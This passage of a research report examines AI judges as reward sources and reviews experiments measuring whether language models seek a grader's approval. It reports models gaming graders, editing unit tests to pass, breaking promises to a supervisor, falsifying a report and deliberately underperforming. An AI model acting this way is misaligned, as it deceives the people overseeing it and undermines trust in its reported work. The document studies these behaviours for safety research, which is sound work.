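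*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence. Nine models from seven families judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. On the main dataset, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and their vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when they agreed.

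Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

All of this evidence comes from text, but voting also gained little on FailBench's robot videos. A low average correlation between judges is not necessarily reassuring, because Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. In the maze, several judges might agree well on ordinary trips but all mistake the block for cheese.

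A second judge is more useful for deciding which episodes people should label. Episodes on which the judges disagree are likely to contain many errors, so people should label more of them. People should also label a random sample of the episodes on which the judges agree, because a shared preference for the proxy will only show up there. The final estimate has to weight each group by its share of all episodes.

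### Does a stricter threshold help?

Guo and colleagues trained a robot policy partly on videos produced by a learned model of the world, and used a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B judge to select the successful ones. The judge accepted too many failures as successes when it was asked for a yes or no. They therefore counted an episode as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and compared both rules on 40 episodes that they had labelled by hand.

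| | Plain yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Share of accepted episodes that are real successes | 65% | 83% |
| Success rate according to the judge (truth: 55%) | 57.5% | 30% |

The stricter rule is better for choosing training data, where the earlier training experiments suggested that false successes do more harm than missed ones. It is much worse for measuring the success rate, because it missed 12 successes and accepted only two failures, which makes its raw score far too low. The plain answers came close to the true rate by luck, because they missed seven successes and accepted eight failures, and these errors nearly cancelled. The correction formula could in principle fix the stricter rule's score, but 40 labels are too few to estimate the error rates well.

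A higher threshold also doesn't remove failures that the judge confidently scores as successes. If the judge gives trips to the yellow block a 0.95 probability of success, a threshold of 0.8 removes many real successes but keeps those trips. Raising the threshold can then make the second mouse look better relative to the first.

### SIMA 2: one family of models in three roles

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D video games using a keyboard and mouse. It is a practical case because Gemini models can fill every role in its training. One proposes tasks, a second is fine-tuned on gameplay to act as the agent, and a third watches the video and gives the reward.

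SIMA Team's main test of generalization used programs instead of the Gemini judge, in two games kept out of the agent's original training. In Minecraft, a program checked the game's state for 50 kinds of task. ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, does not expose its state, so programs looked for on-screen text that signals success. For many of these tasks, the text had to stay visible for several seconds, which makes it less likely that an agent succeeds by accident while pursuing something else. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In some of the training games, where no program could determine success, five people rated each video.

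These scores don't depend on the judge, but they show only whether the agent succeeded. A failure could come from a wrong goal, poor control or a hard task. To gauge the difficulty, SIMA Team had people play the same games for the first time. On a subset of tasks, these players succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The team also observed that people tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly. This suggests that the agent's failures came more from a lack of competence than from a wrong goal.

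SIMA 2's original reinforcement learning also used programmed checks for its rewards, so the held-out results are weak evidence about agents trained on a judge's reward. SIMA 2 later trained on a judge's reward in ASKA, where a Gemini model scored each video from 0 to 100 for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counted as success. SIMA Team had adjusted the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of trajectory pairs. They do not report the judge's sensitivity or specificity in ASKA, and agreement about which of two attempts is better does not show that 50 is the right cut-off for success.

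On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the agent initially scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of experienced human players. These scores came from the same reward model that trained the agent. They may reflect real learning, but an agent that had found the judge's weaknesses would also score well. Since the agent and the judge are both Gemini models, they may also make the same mistakes. If both mistake another building for a rain collector, the agent will walk to that building and the judge will approve.

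SIMA Team ran one test that did not depend on the reward model's scores. A person gave the improved agent instructions for working through ASKA's sequence of buildings and tools. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is good evidence of new skills, but because a person chose each step, the test is weak evidence of what the agent pursues when the instruction is ambiguous. SIMA Team could also have run a stronger check, because the screen-text programs for ASKA already existed. Scoring the agent with them before and after practice would show how much of the gain was real.

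SIMA 2 came closest to this report's experiment in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. The agent practised in generated cities, with rewards from the Gemini judge, and was then tested in generated natural landscapes, where its scores rose on most tasks. A generated world has no programmed game state to check, so people would have to watch the videos to confirm such a result.

### What an experiment should report

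The following protocol is short enough to use in practice. It assumes the design described earlier, with several agents per condition and, where a true reward exists, twins trained on it.

1. Before testing, write down the intended outcome, each proxy outcome, and what counts as neither. Fix the judge's version, prompt, video frames and threshold.
2. Fix a rule for answers the software cannot read, and report how often it applied. In one of Yang, Hou and Yang's experiments, an unreadable first answer counted as a vote for option A, and nobody had recorded how often that happened, so they could not tell how much of a large improvement was real.
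3. Run scripted episodes of the intended outcome, each proxy and ordinary failure in the held-out environment. Report how many of each the judge accepted.
4. Give the true shares of intended, proxy and neither for every agent, in both the training and held-out environments. Use the simulator's state where possible. Otherwise, have people who don't know the condition label a random sample, and report how often they disagreed.
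5. Print the judge's raw score beside the true shares, with its acceptance rate for each outcome and the number of labelled episodes behind each rate.
6. If the headline figure is a corrected score, state which agents and environments supplied the error rates, and give an interval that includes the uncertainty in those rates.
7. Count episodes rather than votes when computing an agent's interval, and count agents when comparing training conditions. Hossain and colleagues found that treating ten judges' votes as separate observations produced a significant result in up to 28% of comparisons where a test on the items themselves did not.

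For the two mice, the core of such a report would fit in a small table.

| In the new mazes | First mouse | Second mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score (training: 86% for both) | 65% | 84.5% |
| Reached the cheese | 90% | 30% |
| Went to the yellow block | No block present | 70% |
| Reached neither | 10% | 0% |
| Trips to the cheese that the judge accepted | 70% | 95% |
| Trips to the block that the judge accepted | No block present | 80% |

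## Has the agent learned the task or the judge's approval?

The proxy goals so far have all been things in the environment, such as a corner of the maze, a yellow block or the wrong drawer. An agent that knows a judge is scoring it could also learn to do whatever it believes the judge approves of. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

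Under this definition, a high reward doesn't make an agent a reward-seeker. A small maze network may run to yellow blocks because a judge kept mistaking them for cheese in training, but the network has no concept of a judge. A language model can have such a concept and act on it. In one test, a user asked a late training checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number, while stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as a clear example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

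### Why broader training may not separate them

Suppose a judge is right in every training maze. One mouse wants the cheese, and another wants the judge's approval and knows that the judge rewards reaching the cheese. Both run to the cheese wherever it is. Moving the cheese out of the corner would therefore reveal a mouse that seeks the corner, but not one that seeks approval.

Mazes in which the judge is wrong don't help either. Write *V^J^*(π; θ) for the return that policy π can expect from the judge's reward in level θ. If the approval-seeker knows what the judge rewards and is as skilled as the task-seeker, then

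$$V^{J}(\pi_{\text{approval}};\theta)\;\ge\;V^{J}(\pi_{\text{task}};\theta)\quad\text{for every training level }\theta$$

The task-seeker and the approval-seeker earn equal returns where the judge is right, and the approval-seeker may earn more where the judge is wrong. Training on the judge's reward therefore never favours the task-seeker, however varied the mazes are. Selecting levels by regret doesn't help either, because an agent that already earns the highest possible reward has no regret. An approval-seeker with mistaken beliefs about the judge loses reward, but Højmark and colleagues worry that training may correct those beliefs without changing its goal.

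The inequality doesn't make approval-seeking likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general point that quite different motivations can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards highly. Approval-seeking is still worth taking seriously because, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, wanting reward is a simple goal that applies in every training task, so training has many chances to reinforce it. The essay also calls this outcome far from certain.

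### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, changing those beliefs should change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues measure whether this happens.

1. They choose two ways of writing code that are equally correct. For example, a Python program can build a list with an explicit for-loop or with a compact one-line form called a comprehension.
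2. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader rewards comprehensions while another party, such as the users, prefers loops. They also describe the reverse world.
3. A language model expands each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
4. They fine-tune one copy of the model under study on the documents from the first world and a second copy on those from the reverse world.
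5. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. The prompts don't mention the parties' preferences.

Let *R* be the share of answers that use comprehensions, *G* the grader and *D* the other party. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap}=R(G\text{ prefers comprehensions},\,D\text{ loops})-R(G\text{ prefers loops},\,D\text{ comprehensions})$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always uses comprehensions out of habit has a gap of zero. The researchers usually average gaps on a log-odds scale, so that changes can still show up when a habit's rate is near 0% or 100%.

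The documents include a second party because early experiments, which described only one party's preference at a time, had a problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that a fictional EU regulation requires comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model with the goal of serving its users could infer that they like whatever the grader rewards. When the documents give the users and the grader conflicting preferences, following the grader no longer serves the users.

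The documents describe only what the parties want. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic fine-tuned models on documents that portray Claude itself as driven to maximize reward. A model trained on such documents might imitate the character in them, which would reveal nothing about its own reasons.

### Why not put the belief in the prompt?

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far less work. But a model may not believe that OpenAI's leadership has a policy on for-loops, and it may recognise a stated conflict between the grader and the leadership as a test.

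Højmark and colleagues also tried the less resource-intensive version. It detected grader-following in both an early and a late checkpoint of o3, but did not consistently show which followed the grader more. The results for GPT-5.5 were more troubling. When the user's message stated the conflict, the gap in the grader's favour was 40 points against users and 19 against the leadership. Adding one line hinting that the task had a hidden purpose changed the gaps to −5 and −9.

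The researchers blame the inconsistent ranking on prompting because they expected later checkpoints to seek reward more, and because training the beliefs into the models produced that order. This is somewhat circular, since a sceptic could take the prompted results as evidence that reward-seeking had not clearly increased. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which would shrink its prompted gaps. GPT-5.5's reversal is better evidence against prompting because it doesn't depend on expecting one model to score higher than another.

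### Does the method recover known goals?

To test whether the measure could identify whom a model aims to please, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it was trained to please. For example, the copy trained to please the grader favoured it over the users by 81 points.

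On three other sets of coding tasks, the copy that was meant to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that this copy had learned its role least well. Its gaps had still moved towards the users compared with the original model's. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result. It also suggests that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the gap's absolute size, which can depend on how convincing each party's documents are.

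A second check used models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that rewarded passing unit tests, and the model had learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the original model's choice between comprehensions and loops shifted by an average of 33 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points after similar training. Redwood independently had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the hacking less deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

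### The late o3 checkpoint and its promise

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run meant to improve o3's capabilities. The run included no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. But the grader's advantage grew unevenly, and two of the four main task sets gave mixed evidence.

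One possible explanation for the growing gap is that later checkpoints recall the documents more often while working. The gap still grew when the analysis was repeated using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. However, this check is weak because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added task sets.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model has to write a program, which requires a file-editing tool, but to get access to the tool it has to promise a supervisor never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model promised and then used the tool anyway.

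| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, but chance variation between copies is unlikely to explain a difference of 78 points. Five repeats of one setting on a smaller model stayed within 6 points of one another.

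The late checkpoint's 87% promise-breaking rate is close to its rate before fine-tuning on the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. For the early checkpoint, both beliefs reduced promise-breaking to well below the original rate. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which would lower the rate under either belief.

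These results are good evidence that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards. They are less direct evidence about pretrained judges, because the grader in the documents scores code during training, with rewards that can be checked automatically. A vision-language judge may be harder for an agent to model, or easier if the judge and agent come from the same model family.

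### New environments or new beliefs?

The belief test changes the agent's beliefs and keeps the environment the same, whereas tests in new mazes do the reverse. It also avoids much of the measurement problem in the previous section, because the experimenter can read the outcome from the code or a log of tool calls instead of relying on a judge to be accurate in an unfamiliar scene.

This method requires the agent to have beliefs about graders, users and developers that documents can change. Højmark and colleagues argue that capable language models have such beliefs because these parties are relevant throughout their training. The method doesn't apply to a small maze network, which receives pictures of walls and cheese and cannot read. Agents such as SIMA 2 act in a visual world but are built on language models, so an experimenter could at least try to teach two copies different facts about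 their judge.

Testing the mouse in new mazes can also fail to reveal that it seeks approval, while changing its beliefs about the judge won't reveal that it goes to the corner out of habit.

### Where the belief test can fail

Fine-tuning on documents changes the model, but the conclusions are about the original. On a separate set of conflicts, the three models with known targets chose their target's preferred action in about 70% of cases before this fine-tuning and in 37–46% afterwards. They still clearly favoured their targets, but the procedure had weakened the disposition it was supposed to measure.

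Documents can also teach a model the wrong belief. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. The team wanted to see whether the model would deliberately underperform. It did underperform, but its reasoning showed that it sometimes believed the unlearning had already happened.

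Other abilities may change as well. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss-20b on documents about a set of rules for its conduct. The model's scores on science questions and instruction-following dropped, then largely recovered with further training. Comparing two copies of a model cancels the side effects they share, but not those that only one set of documents produces. Højmark and colleagues did not compare their models broadly before and after fine-tuning.

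A small gap is hard to interpret because models often fail to use what they have learned. They could usually answer direct questions about the grader's preference, but might never consider it on harder tasks. Reward-seeking can also depend on the setting. A model might consider graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation, so a result on short Python problems is weak evidence of how it would behave on a long project.

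Training a belief into the model removes one clue that it is being tested, but the task itself can still look like a test. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint recalled that the leadership condemns broken promises and wondered whether the task was testing for that. It decided that the grader would only run unit tests, and broke its promise. The researchers also searched about 80,000 answers for doubts about the implanted facts and found no clear case. In one answer, a model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring, but later still seemed to believe the information. The search could find only doubts that a model wrote down, and more capable models may notice more.

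Finally, the measure doesn't show why a model wants approval. A terminal reward-seeker wants it for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification so that it can pursue another goal later. Both seek the grader's approval while it judges them, but the instrumental one has no reason to continue once the grader can't affect its other goal. The follow-up considers current reward-seeking mostly terminal and suggests testing this by changing whether the model believes graders can affect its long-term goals. An instrumental reward-seeker should stop seeking approval from graders it believes can't affect those goals.

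*Fitness-Seekers* describes a different check, the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment. A model whose only goal is immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, while one with longer-term plans has reason not to. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and the model may expect the developers to interrupt and train the behaviour away.

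### A three-way test

The environment test and the belief test can be combined so that the task, an environmental proxy and the judge's approval each require a different action. Højmark and colleagues built their three models with known targets in a similar way, using tasks where no answer could satisfy more than one party. The version proposed here replaces one of those parties with the environmental proxy.

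Suppose a language model controls the mouse and is instructed to fetch the cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the corner, there were no yellow blocks, and an audit found no wrong rewards. In the test mazes, the cheese is elsewhere, a wooden cube is in the corner, and a yellow block is in a third place. The mouse can bring back only one object.

The experimenter needs conditions, such as unusual lighting, in which the judge mistakenly accepts the block and rejects the real cheese. If the judge accepts both, an agent that seeks approval has no reason to prefer the block. A wrong-object failure like those in the drawer experiments can serve the same purpose if the judge scores it above a true success. Before the test begins, the experimenter can use scripted trips to each object to confirm that the judge makes this mistake.

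| Object the mouse fetches | Completes the task | Follows the location proxy | Wins the judge's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Yes | No | No |
| Cube in the corner | No | Yes | No |
| Yellow block | No | No | Yes |

A mouse that fetches the block might be seeking the judge's approval or might just like yellow. To find out which, the experimenter fine-tunes two copies of the mouse on documents. Both copies learn that the designers want real cheese, so that neither infers the designers' wishes from the judge's verdicts. The first also learns, correctly, that the judge accepts yellow blocks and rejects cheese in this light, while the second is taught, falsely, that the judge accepts only cheese. The mice receive no reward during the test, and the positions of the cheese and the block vary from maze to maze.

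| First copy fetches | Second copy fetches | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Cheese | It pursues the task, or it did not think about the judge |
| Cube | Cube | It learned the location proxy |
| Block | Cheese | It seeks the judge's approval |
| Block | Block | It is drawn to the block for another reason, such as its colour |
| Often nothing | Often nothing | It has lost competence |
| Cube | Cheese | The documents changed more than the belief about the judge |

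The first row needs the most care, because a model that fails to recall the documents looks the same as one that pursues the task. The experimenter can ask both copies what the judge accepts, but this checks only whether they learned the fact, not whether they use it. A better control is a third model deliberately trained to please the judge. If this model doesn't switch objects when its beliefs change, the test cannot detect approval-seeking in that setting.

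Real agents will probably give mixed results. In an invented example, the first copy fetches the cheese in 20% of mazes, the cube in 25% and the block in 55%, while the second fetches them in 70%, 25% and 5%. The cube's share is the same under both beliefs, so about a quarter of the behaviour follows location. The block's share changes by 50 percentage points with the belief, so about half of the first copy's behaviour is approval-seeking. An experimenter who measured only how often the first copy fetched the cheese would see that it failed in 80% of mazes, but not that two different goals were responsible.

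The two goals also need different remedies. More varied mazes should weaken the goal of reaching the corner. But because of the inequality above, we can't rely on them to weaken approval-seeking if the same judge supplies the reward. Correcting the judge's mistake about yellow blocks would remove the incentive to fetch them, but the mouse might still look for other mistakes. The follow-up discusses one possible remedy, inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the rewarded behaviour is what they intend, so that it never earns reward by disregarding their wishes. The team expects this to slow the growth of reward-seeking at best.

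Only the first half of the test is possible for a small maze network. The experimenter can place the cheese, the cube and the block in different corners and count where the mouse goes. A preference for the block would suggest that the mouse was responding to its colour or had received wrong rewards in training, and auditing the training episodes could help determine which.
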